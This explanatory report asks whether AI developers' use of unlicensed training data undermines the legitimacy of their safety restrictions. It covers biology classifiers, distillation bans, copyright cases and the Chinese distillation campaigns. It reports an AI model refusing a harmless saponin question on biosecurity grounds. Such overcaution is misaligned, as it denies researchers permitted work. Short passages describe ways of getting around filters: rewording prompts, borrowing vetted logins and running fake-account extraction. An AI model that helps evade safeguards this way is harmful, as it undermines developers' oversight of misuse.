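# Public Acceptance of AI Safety Restrictions When AI Developers Are Seen as Hypocritical

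## What are AI safety restrictions, and what makes one legitimate?

AI safety restrictions are limits on how people build, release or use AI systems, with the stated purpose of preventing harm. Some are rules an AI company sets for its customers, such as a refusal to help with weapons. Others target competing companies, and some are laws that bind the AI companies themselves. The companies behind many of these rules have faced years of complaints that they built their products from other people's books, articles, pictures and code without permission. Critics call this hypocrisy, meaning that the companies enforce a standard on others that they do not keep themselves. Whether this charge should weaken a safety rule and whether it does in practice are separate questions, and both depend on what people mean by a legitimate rule.

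In September 2026 Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist at the University of Birmingham, wrote a research task for a handful of AI models about saponin, a soap-like plant compound that laboratories use to burst the human cells in a patient's sample. An enzyme then destroys the human DNA, so that what remains to be sequenced comes mostly from microbes. Quick asked how saponin acts on cell membranes and why the method works best in very salty conditions. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the US company Anthropic, refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, answered, as did all four open-weight models (which anyone can download and run). Quick graded two of the open models' answers above Opus 5's, as he and his colleague Bede Constantinides report in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026). The test used one question and one judge, and the two winners ran at a higher effort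 setting than Opus 5, but these limits weaken the ranking more than the evidence of the refusal.

Anthropic had also trained its models on books that it had not licensed, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated copies. A biologist who meets a refusal like Quick's might therefore object to the rule because it blocks harmless work, to how the company made it because nobody consulted her and she cannot appeal, or to the company itself because she thinks it has no standing to lecture others about misuse. These complaints need different remedies. A more accurate filter would address the objection to the rule, but not an objection to the company's use of pirated books. Constantinides and Quick complain only of "overly sensitive guardrails", and their post does not mention training data.

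### How the models and the filters work

A chatbot starts out as a program that predicts text. Its developer gathers an enormous amount of writing, much of it by scraping, the automated copying of material from websites, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the program assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the program gave to the token the human author actually wrote. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. The software adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later rounds of training, on example conversations and ratings of answers, turn the program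 into an assistant that answers most questions and declines some.

A trained model contains weights rather than a library of files, although models can reproduce some passages nearly word for word. No step in training requires an author's consent, and authors usually cannot find out whether their work was used. For example, *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists training data and methods among the things Anthropic did not disclose when it released its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

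Distillation trains a model on text written by another model instead of by people. A developer sends a strong model many prompts, saves the replies, and trains its own model to produce them, with the same kind of penalty for a bad guess as in training on human text. This usually costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Companies routinely distil their own large models into small, cheap ones, but disputes arise when a company distils another company's model.

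A safety classifier is a smaller model that screens the main model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company makes one. Staff write rules for which biology requests count as dangerous, produce training examples from the rules, train the classifier on them and then check that it still catches what it should. Requests range from plainly harmless, through dual-use (useful for both medicines and weapons), to plainly harmful. Anthropic deliberately sets the cut-off for blocking within the harmless range, and it calls the part of that range past the cut-off a safety margin. Requests in the margin are very likely benign, but the classifier blocks them anyway, which produces false positives. The company's reason is that people who mean harm know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

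A block doesn't always end the conversation. In a fallback, the system sends the flagged request to a less capable model, tells the user about the switch, and labels the answer with that model's name. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5 or Fable 5.1* says the classifiers also scan files, search results and anything else the model takes in, so text the user never typed can trigger them. Customers who connect their own software to the model get a fallback only if they have set one up.

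### Restrictions on users, on rivals and on developers

Anthropic's biology classifier restricts users. Anthropic decides what it blocks after asking experts inside and outside the company for comments. Biologists bear most of the burden, which is partly financial because Anthropic charges for blocked requests even when the model has not begun to respond. Anthropic says on its help page that the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that model and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying system, and approved life scientists may apply for the version with fewer blocks.

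The reasons for the filter are hard to check because they rest on Anthropic's own tests, which Anthropic says show that Fable 5 could give an attacker abilities he could not find elsewhere. Outside testers have examined whether people can break through the safeguards, but that doesn't establish how broad the safeguards need to be. The filters also make it harder to measure the model independently. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, describes evaluators searching through logs to separate Fable 5's answers from those of the weaker model that had replaced it.

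Anthropic's block on distillation restricts rivals and uses the same system. In its June 2026 launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic said it had identified large-scale attempts to extract Claude's abilities in order to train competing models "in authoritarian countries", and that such models might reach the public without safeguards. Requests that look like part of such an attempt go to a weaker model. The help page adds a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models, such as designing specialised chips, and gives no separate reason for blocking them. Anthropic again decides what to restrict, which burdens competitors and honest engineers whose work resembles theirs. The evidence is in the company's own traffic records, so a rival or a journalist has little to check it against.

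Turning biologists away loses Anthropic paying customers, which is some evidence that it takes the danger seriously. Blocking distillation would protect its business even if the danger were imaginary. That doesn't make the stated reason false, but an outsider who already distrusts the company has less reason to believe it.

Governments impose restrictions on developers. In 2026 the United States placed export controls on Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew the model and later restored it to some US organisations with the government's approval. China goes further and requires companies to get a licence before offering a generative model to the public. Officials decide on these restrictions, while developers lose sales and customers lose the service. In principle, courts and legislatures can demand an agency's reasons, but governments often keep national security reasoning secret. Distrust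 of AI companies may increase support for these restrictions rather than reduce it, because a person who thinks a developer is dishonest has a motive to want it restricted.

### What "legitimate" means

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) asked why people obey commands. He thought habit, affection, ideals and personal advantage all play a part, but that even together they are too unreliable a basis for a system of rule. Rulers in every such system therefore also try to cultivate a belief in its legitimacy. Weber classified systems by what that belief rests on: the legality of the rules and of the offices under them, the sanctity of old tradition, or devotion to an exceptional person. He treated legitimacy as only the probability that people would hold the appropriate attitudes and act accordingly, and did not ask whether the ruler deserved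 obedience.

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a rule-maker has the right to make a rule and that the rule deserves to be followed. Philosophers usually mean normative legitimacy, which is whether the rule-maker really has that right, whatever anybody believes. Surveys can measure perceived legitimacy, but they can't settle whether a rule-maker has the normative kind.

In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), the political theorist David Beetham called Weber's influence on this subject "an almost unqualified disaster". He argued that if legitimacy were only belief, a ruler could gain it through good enough publicity, and the communist governments of Eastern Europe would have fallen in 1989 because of poor public relations. For Beetham, a power relation is legitimate when people's beliefs can justify it, not simply when people believe it is legitimate. His account has three levels: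 the power must conform to established rules, beliefs shared by rulers and ruled must be able to justify those rules, and the ruled must have shown consent through a recognised action, such as voting or signing a contract. He measures power against the values of the society in question, rather than the universal values of the philosopher's standard.

On Beetham's account, an arrangement can lose legitimacy before anyone notices. His example is the British electoral system, which lost legitimacy as seats in parliament diverged from votes cast, although the public still believed in representation. The charge of hypocrisy against AI developers has much the same form. Beetham's second level requires that power-holders have the qualities appropriate to their power, and that the arrangement serve a recognisably general interest. A company that forbids others to copy its model's outputs, after copying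 other people's books, is vulnerable on both counts even while its customers are content. But the test depends on shared beliefs. Developers and many writers disagree about whether training on published text wrongs anybody, and where they hold no common standard, the test is harder to apply.

Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, applied the idea to organisations and distinguished three types of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on an audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on its approval, and cognitive legitimacy on whether something is comprehensible or taken for granted. *Moral multiplexity*, by Reinecke, Bommel and colleagues, describes the cognitive type as a matter of subconscious assumptions. For example, few people ask a pharmacist to justify why prescriptions exist.

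Pragmatically, blocking Quick's question gave him no benefit, though a programmer who never asks about biology might benefit, since Anthropic says that broad filters let it release Fable 5 sooner, by weeks or months. Morally, he could support keeping dangerous biology away from attackers and still think this block did nothing to achieve that. The block is weakest on cognitive legitimacy, because users will struggle to take for granted a rule they cannot predict. Constantinides reports that in the same week an earlier Opus model refused test prompts about the structure of DNA and freely discussed the genomics of disease-causing viruses. The unlicensed books mainly affect moral legitimacy, and a user can strongly disapprove of them while finding the product useful and its limits ordinary.

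### Trust, acceptance and compliance

Trust is the expectation that someone is honest and competent enough to rely on. Acceptance means approving of a rule or at least tolerating it, and compliance means obeying it for any reason. Researchers often conflate such concepts. *Toward an Integrated Framework of Institutional Legitimacy*, a conference abstract, notes that trust, legitimacy and the felt obligation to obey appear in different positions and orders across the field's models.

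Accepting a rule, trusting its maker and complying with it can each occur without the other two. A biologist who thinks Anthropic dishonest and the saponin block absurd might still drop her question because her university pays for no other model. Weber too noted that people may submit simply because they have no acceptable alternative. A colleague might support keeping AI out of risky biology but believe nothing the company says, and reword his own question until the filter lets it through, much as drivers who favour speed limits still speed. Their head of department might consider Anthropic's staff honest and able but think they got this rule wrong, and borrow a login from a vetted laboratory to get around it.

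The word "trust" can therefore mislead when used loosely. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a blog post by the biology software company LatchBio, states that refusals reduce trust in AI tools and quotes a bioengineer, Patrick Boyle, whose daily experience with them is "one of frustration". Frustration is doubt about whether the tool will do the job, and a person can feel it while believing that the toolmaker is principled. People also don't always act on their judgments. *From Judgment to Action* (2026) notes that research on legitimacy has mostly assumed that they do, so a poll showing that people disapprove of a rule does not show that they disobey it.

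Automatic filters complicate compliance further, because a classifier blocks a request whether or not the user agrees with the restriction. The user can give up, accept the weaker model's answer, try to trick the filter, or leave for another service. Constantinides and Quick recommend keeping a backup model. Leaving breaks no rule, but it can defeat a restriction's purpose if people with bad intentions find equally useful help elsewhere. Constantinides and Quick's test can't show that such people would find it, because the test used a harmless question.

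### Rules made by contract and rules made by law

A statute fits Weber's legal type of authority, in which people owe obedience to an impersonal order and officials may command only within the scope of their office. An AI company holds no such office, and its rules reach users as clauses in a contract. Weber allowed that authority can begin in a free contract, as an employer's authority over a worker does. But he held that a monopolist does not have authority merely because it can dictate terms. Authority also requires supervision and commands that people obey because they are commands, whatever their content. An AI developer falls somewhere between the employer and the monopolist. Its customers can leave, but it also watches them. Anthropic, for example, generally keeps all traffic on its most powerful models for 30 days to look for misuse.

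Beetham would count entering a contract as consent, even from self-interest, but the terms of AI services give reason to doubt that clicking "accept" amounts to consent. *Private ordering, generative AI and the 'platformisation paradigm'* (Edwards, Szpotakowski et al., 2025) examined the terms of 13 generative AI services as they stood in early 2023. Consumers mostly do not read such terms and cannot negotiate them. The terms made users liable for infringing outputs, and no provider acknowledged in them that infringement might come from its own training on works used without consent. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort et al., 2026) found a similar imbalance in six services' terms from November 2025. Providers could change the service without notice, and they limited what users did with outputs while using the same outputs for a wide variety of their own purposes.

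A company needs no public mandate to turn down a job, just as a locksmith may decline to teach lock-picking. This argument justifies a developer's refusals to customers fairly well. It is much weaker when the developer asks a government to bind its competitors, because the state then enforces the rule and the public may expect a public justification. The line between private and public restrictions is also shifting. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes an access programme for life scientists that the company is setting up in partnership with the US government, so the decision about which biologists may use the strongest models will not be purely private, but it will not be made through legislation either.

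Weber remarked in passing that the legitimacy of a system of authority has a definite connection to the legitimacy of property. The connection is unusually direct for AI developers because their right to set terms for a model's use comes from owning it. Many writers and artists dispute the developers' right to the material used to train it.

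## Why are AI developers accused of taking other people's work unfairly?

Some people who say that AI developers stole their training data mean that the copying broke the law. Others think it was wrong to copy without asking, whatever the law allows, and others object mainly that developers made fortunes from the material while its authors got nothing. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic had acted lawfully in training its models on books, but had no right to build a library of pirated copies. The ruling addressed the legal complaint but did not settle whether Anthropic should have asked the authors or shared its revenue with them.

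### Where the training data came from

Much of the text used to train AI models comes from ordinary web pages. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive, has stored hundreds of billions of pages since 2008, according to *Consent in Crisis*, a study by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues from the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The archive scrapes pages with programs called crawlers, and developers filter them into training collections. The New York Times reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had also transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to help train GPT-4.

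The fullest public record of how an AI developer obtained books concerns Anthropic, because authors sued the company and the court described what its files contained. According to Judge William Alsup's 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, in early 2021. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis, and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. Alsup found that Anthropic knew both were shadow libraries, which give away copyrighted books without permission. He wrote that the company could have bought the books but preferred to steal them to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "legal/practice/business slog".

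Anthropic later became uneasy about training on pirated books, though it kept them. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project. Turvey wrote to major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse, and instead bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Alsup noted that another large technology company soon reached a licensing deal with a major publisher, so at least some licences were available. Authors normally earn no royalty on a second-hand sale, so many earned nothing from Anthropic even when it acquired their books lawfully.

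Similarly, Meta first tried to license books from publishers, according to Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case, but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors’ Revenge*. Authors later accused it of downloading pirated copies.

### What website owners asked for

Since 1995, website owners have been able to turn crawlers away with a file called robots.txt, which specifies the parts of a site each named crawler may visit. The law does not enforce the file, but all the major search engines follow it. Longpre and his colleagues of the Data Provenance Initiative studied how owners' instructions changed as AI companies began to collect their pages.

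The researchers took the 2,000 websites that supplied the most text to each of three public training collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. This gave about 3,950 sites after removing duplicates. They added 10,000 sites chosen at random from the roughly ten million that appear in all three collections. They used an internet archive to recover each site's robots.txt file and terms of service for each month from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a site's text as restricted if its robots.txt barred at least one crawler on their list from the whole site. The list covered crawlers from five AI developers and some non-profit archives.

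In mid-2023 about 1% of the text in the collections was restricted in this sense. By April 2024 the figure was 5–7%, and among the largest sites it had risen within a year from under 3% to 20–33%. News publishers had the largest increase, from 3% of their text to nearly 45%. Owners also restricted some developers more than others. In the largest C4 sites they blocked OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of the text, Anthropic's from 13.3% and Meta's from only 4.1%, a pattern that favours companies whose crawlers are less well known. Terms of service restricted more text than robots.txt did, with some limit on the use of 45–55% of all the text. Some of these terms forbid using a site's content to build a competing service, much as AI developers' own terms forbid training rival models on their outputs.

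These figures measure what owners wanted, not what crawlers did. Longpre and colleagues say that most crawlers ignore terms of service in practice, but they did not test whether any particular developer disobeyed a robots.txt file. The timing also complicates the accusation, because the pages in C4 date from April 2019 and refusals rose sharply only in 2023, after OpenAI and Google gave their AI crawlers names that an owner could list. Much of the text in the earlier models was therefore used without the developer asking permission, but also without the owner having refused it. Longpre and colleagues take no position on whether silence in those years amounted to consent. An owner's refusal also may not reflect the author's wishes, since a company that runs a forum sets the rules for posts its members wrote.

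The researchers forecast from the trend to April 2024 that another 2–4% of the text would become fully restricted within a year. Since then, technical blocks have begun to enforce some refusals. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, made blocking AI crawlers the default for new customers. A crawler can ignore a robots.txt file, but a network-level block stops it until somebody finds a way around the block.

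### Bartz v. Anthropic

The novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. Anthropic answered that its copying was fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying of protected works without permission. A judge weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

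Alsup first had to decide how many uses there were, because each needs its own justification. Anthropic argued that there was one, training, and that the pirated copies were a reasonably necessary step towards it. The authors argued that there were at least two, building a permanent library and training models on selections from it. The evidence supported the authors. Anthropic had planned to keep everything "forever", including books it had decided never to train on again. It had also resisted telling the court exactly which books it had used for training, and Alsup held the gaps in the record against the company.

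He ruled that training was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative", meaning that it used the books for a purpose very different from that of the originals. He also found that scanning the purchased books was fair use, because each scan replaced a paper copy without adding a new one. But he ruled that building the library from pirated copies was not fair use, and that the later training did not excuse it.

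The first conclusion depended on what the authors argued. They did not claim that Claude had ever given a user a copy of their books, and Anthropic had placed filters between the model and the public. Alsup accepted for the sake of argument that the models had memorised many works almost word for word, and still found the training fair. A case about copied passages in a chatbot's answers could end differently.

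Judge Alsup also left open whether a developer may download pirated books, train on them and then delete them. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) quotes him as writing that pirating books available elsewhere is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the company trains on them and immediately deletes them. But he did not rest his decision on that rule, because Anthropic had kept its copies.

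Anthropic and the authors agreed to settle in August 2025, before any trial over the pirated library. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement in July 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). The $1.5 billion fund covers 482,460 books, at about $3,000 each before costs. That is four times the $750 minimum that US law sets for ordinary infringement, and about 2% of the $150,000 maximum for wilful infringement. The judge thought the settlement adequate partly because the authors might have lost at trial and received nothing.

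In the settlement, authors gave up their claims over past copying but kept any claim about Claude's outputs and about anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. The payment did not buy Anthropic a licence. The settlement also sets no precedent, so it does not bind other developers, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out. To qualify, a book needed a standard identification number and a timely US copyright registration, which excluded large numbers of pirated works, according to *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) from Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about bad deals. By early September 2026, the blog reports, two groups of lawyers had appealed over fees, and one author had appealed over the excluded books and the size of the payments. About 100 authors and publishers had rejected the settlement and brought their own suits.

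### What other courts have decided

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors over the training of its Llama models. He reached the same result on training for different reasons, and was much less friendly to developers. He worried that AI could flood the market with cheap books and so reduce sales of human ones, even if no AI book copied any particular original. Lawyers call this market dilution. Meta won because the authors had hardly argued the point and had no evidence for it. Chhabria added that plaintiffs with better evidence would "often win", and that AI might keep "the next Agatha Christie" from being noticed. Alsup, by contrast, had recognised that Claude could help people write competing books but did not think this made the training unfair. McDonald Hopkins' *Meta wins narrow fair use battle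 on behalf of AI developers* explains that the authors' separate claim that Meta downloaded from shadow libraries still went ahead.

The first US appeals court to decide whether AI training was fair use ruled against the developer. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' service, Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. A contractor for ROSS used thousands of these headnotes to write the questions in about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a question with better and worse answers from real judgments. In September 2026, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that the headnotes were original enough for copyright. She also held that ROSS's use was not fair, because ROSS meant to compete directly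 with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

ROSS's program only retrieved passages from existing judgments and wrote nothing new. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that theirs was not a generative AI case. Headnotes are less creative than novels, which should have helped ROSS compared with chatbot developers. But ROSS also competed more directly with its source than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI do with theirs, which should have hurt its case. Jahner (2026) pointed out this difference in competition before the hearing, in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*.

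In Britain, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator. According to *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026), the High Court held Stability liable for trade mark infringement in the generator's outputs. But Getty had dropped its claim about training during the trial because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. It lost its remaining copyright claim in November 2025. The judgment therefore leaves largely open whether British law permits training on other people's pictures.

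The largest open case is in New York, where one judge is handling many suits against OpenAI together. In October 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether he could decide fair use without a trial. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, filed a brief arguing that a working market in training licences already exists and that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against a developer. The courts have neither found AI training in general to be theft nor cleared it. The rulings against developers so far concern pirated libraries and a developer that competed directly with the copyright owner, while the rulings for developers rest on the lack of strong evidence that authors were harmed or on the absence of copied outputs.

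### Copying without asking

A person can accept Alsup's ruling and still think Anthropic should have asked first. Developers answer this complaint most clearly outside court, when they argue about what the law should be. In 2025 the British government was considering letting developers copy works for training unless the owner opted out. OpenAI opposes the opt-out in its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) and asks for a broad exception that would let developers copy works without offering one.

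OpenAI argued that spam filters, translation software and medical research tools are also trained on large bodies of text and do not compete with the people who wrote it. It also said that developers cannot easily tell which works are off limits, because no technical standard for opting out has been agreed, and that they cannot remove a work's influence from a trained model afterwards. It pointed out that models do not store their training texts in a database, but that doesn't address an author's objection to the copying itself.

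In the response, OpenAI warned that most copyrighted data might become unavailable if owners could opt out easily and collectively. In other words, it expected many of the people whose work it wanted to refuse. It therefore cannot argue that authors would have agreed, so its defence rests on the public benefit of the technology. ROSS also appealed to public benefit when it challenged the ruling against it. It said in its brief that its product had "radically promoted scientific progress" (quoted in Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ*, 2025), and later told the judges that fair use for training was "paramount" to national security (Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case*, 2026).

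These arguments may be sound. Copyright law has always allowed some uses that owners dislike, and letting every owner refuse would make some useful research very hard. But developers also defend their safety restrictions by saying that the public interest outweighs what a user or rival wants. A writer whose objections were overridden on those grounds has some reason to be suspicious when the same company uses them to justify a restriction.

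OpenAI suggested in writing that Britain could limit the exception to lawfully obtained copies, forbid other uses of those copies, and require reasonable steps against infringing outputs. Anthropic's pirated library would not have met the first two conditions. A developer can therefore defend training without permission and still condemn piracy. Critics who treat the two as one offence miss this distinction.

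### Who gained from it

People can still object to a developer profiting from others' work even where asking permission was impractical. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic valued books like the plaintiffs' most for their good writing, and the service it trained on them was bringing in more than a billion dollars a year. The company could have paid staff writers and engineers to produce substitutes, but that would have cost more, so part of its saving came from other people's work.

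OpenAI replies that creators do share in the gains. It told the British government that developers pay for material that is not on the open market and sign partnerships with news organisations, and that the creative industries of the United States and Japan have kept growing under permissive rules. That growth doesn't show that the writers and artists whose work went into the models did well, since the gains could go mostly to studios and record companies. OpenAI also argued that compulsory licensing would favour the largest technology companies, which own vast stores of data and can afford to buy more. This argument is stronger, although OpenAI was then planning to invest $500 billion in infrastructure. Meta went further and told Chhabria that making developers pay for text would harm the public interest. He rejected the argument, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms,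 Inc* records, but agreed that Meta's model would help people create new work.

The Anthropic settlement shows how hard it is to satisfy this complaint, even with a lot of money. If a publishing contract is still in force, the author and publisher split the payment equally by default. The blog Writer Beware calculates that the publisher Bloomsbury, with 14,087 eligible titles, stands to receive about $21 million. Authors replying to the blog's posts were bitter about this, and much of their anger was directed at publishers, some of which had failed to register their authors' copyrights. But one commenter wrote that a relative with several scholarly books in the settlement was happy to be paid and happy that Claude drew on them.

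### How many people think of AI as a thief

Lawsuits and angry replies come from people who feel wronged, so they are a poor guide to what everyone else thinks. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) is a better one. The researchers asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and explain their answer. They recruited about 1,000 people a month for twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024, in samples that closely matched the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and education. After removing answers that seemed to be written by a chatbot, they had 11,790 metaphors. They used software to group these by meaning, then merged the groups by hand into 20 common types.

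"Thief" was one of the 20 metaphors, alongside tool, friend, library, brain and god. People who gave it tended to trust AI less and to be less willing to use it, and it was among the metaphors that best predicted these attitudes. But Americans generally described AI as warm and competent, and the warmth of their metaphors rose by 41% over the period, while authors and artists were already suing. The metaphors, together with the warmth, competence and human likeness they implied, accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in trust. They may also be a result of people's attitudes rather than a cause, because someone who already dislikes AI has a reason to choose an unflattering metaphor.

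The study is a good measure of what comes to mind when people think about AI, and theft is evidently not the first thing for most of them. It is a weaker measure of whether they would object to unlicensed training if someone described it to them. The question was about how AI works and the trust scale was about AI, but the accusation of hypocrisy is about the companies. Somebody could call AI a helpful librarian and still think authors should be paid. The answers also predate the Bartz ruling and settlement, which gave the accusation far more publicity.

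Creators have more at stake, and the response to the Anthropic settlement reflects this. By April 2026 rightsholders had claimed payment for 91.3% of the books covered, whereas by some estimates fewer than one in ten eligible people take part in a typical class action. However, a claim for $3,000 is weak evidence of moral outrage, and a publisher could claim for thousands of titles at once. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California counted only 350 valid requests to leave the settlement and 54 objections or comments. Many objectors wanted a larger payment or their own books included, which suggests that money mattered a good deal to them, whatever they thought about consent.

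Authors also disagree about the law. The Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the ruling against ROSS as a disservice to fair use. The group argues that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. Writers also depend on fair use when they quote or parody others, so a rule strict enough to stop AI developers could restrict writers too.

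## What happened when AI developers accused rivals of copying their models?

Many AI developers trained their models on other people's writing without asking, yet their terms of service ban customers from using those models' outputs to build a competing model. Since January 2025, American developers have accused Chinese rivals of breaking this rule through distillation. They have also asked the US government to act, partly because, they say, the copies are dangerous. When Anthropic published its first detailed accusation, in February 2026, critics replied within a day that it was complaining about methods it had used itself.

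### The bans and the courts

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that American courts would enforce these bans. A publisher can license a novel because copyright lets it stop others from copying it. But copyright mostly does not cover text written by a machine, and a model's weights may be too functional to qualify either. Several developers also disclaim ownership of the outputs, or assign the rights to the customer, while forbidding the customer to compete with them.

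Without copyright, a developer has to rely mainly on contract, which in the United States is a matter of state law. Under a doctrine called preemption, federal copyright law can override state-law claims that would recreate copyright where Congress didn't grant it. Henderson and Lemley think that preemption threatens bans on competition more than bans on harmful uses, and that the federal laws against hacking and against breaking digital locks offer little help. When they wrote, customers routinely broke such terms, but developers had only suspended accounts, and none had gone to court for damages or an injunction. The lack of lawsuits doesn't show how a judge would rule, but it may suggest that the companies weren't confident of winning.

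These contracts are weak, which is also a problem for safety, because the same terms forbid customers from using a model for disinformation and other harm. Henderson and Lemley accept that developers would lose one of their few tools against misuse. They still prefer that legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid, because private bans can also deter honest research and restrict competition.

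### From DeepSeek to Alibaba

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but gave no details. R1's own licence explicitly allows others to distil it.

The first detailed accusation came a year later, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). It accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for only about 1%. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the labs used resellers that ran networks of false accounts. Anthropic said it had identified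 the labs from internet addresses and other technical traces, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Google and OpenAI made similar accusations the same month, according to the national security site Lawfare.

In June Anthropic complained about Alibaba in a letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports that the letter arrived before a hearing on AI. In the letter, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April and June to operators affiliated with Alibaba.

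By September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic was attributing over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba for May to July alone. It also accused seven Chinese labs of conduct that went well beyond breaking its terms. Anthropic said resellers had opened accounts with stolen payment cards and used access keys stolen from legitimate companies. Moonshot had secretly passed its customers' requests to Claude, including some that contained confidential data, and presented the answers as those of its Kimi model. It had passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. MiniMax had set up a shell company that sold access to American models, apparently to collect the conversations.

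The US government took up the complaint in stages. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly Chinese actors of deliberate, large-scale copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The same month, the State Department told embassies to draw attention to the alleged theft (Quartz, 2026, citing Reuters). In July, within a week of Moonshot's release of its Kimi K3 model, Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop it (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*). His claim does not fit well with Anthropic's September account, in which the vast majority of the relayed Moonshot requests went to Opus, a less capable line of models. Moonshot also had little time to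 use Fable 5, which came out only in June.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies. The agencies inferred from the scale of the copying that it was a critical part of China's industrial policy, CyberScoop reports. At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling models, according to Ruberry (2026). In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models.

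The evidence that Chinese labs distilled American models is stronger than the evidence of how much it helped them. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, called the evidence of distillation strong but thought it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. Toner leads a Georgetown University research centre on emerging technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board. She pointed out that distillation supplies training data but the lab must still design and train the model, and that Chinese engineers are inventive. She testified in April, before the much larger Alibaba figures came out, but a count of exchanges doesn't measure how much a model learned from them.

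Anthropic has since published one relevant test. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that a model distilled from the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the problems in a programming test, while one that learned from summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8%. The gap measures the benefit of having the full reasoning instead of summaries, not the total benefit of copying the model.

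### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

Anthropic argues that copying is unsafe because a copy acquires the original's abilities without its limits. A rival that trains a model on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation, does not get the filters around Claude, and Anthropic says labs have released distilled models without comparable filters. Anthropic also says it found in its own research that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied conversations contain little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over. If the rival publishes the model's weights, other people can remove any safeguards it added.

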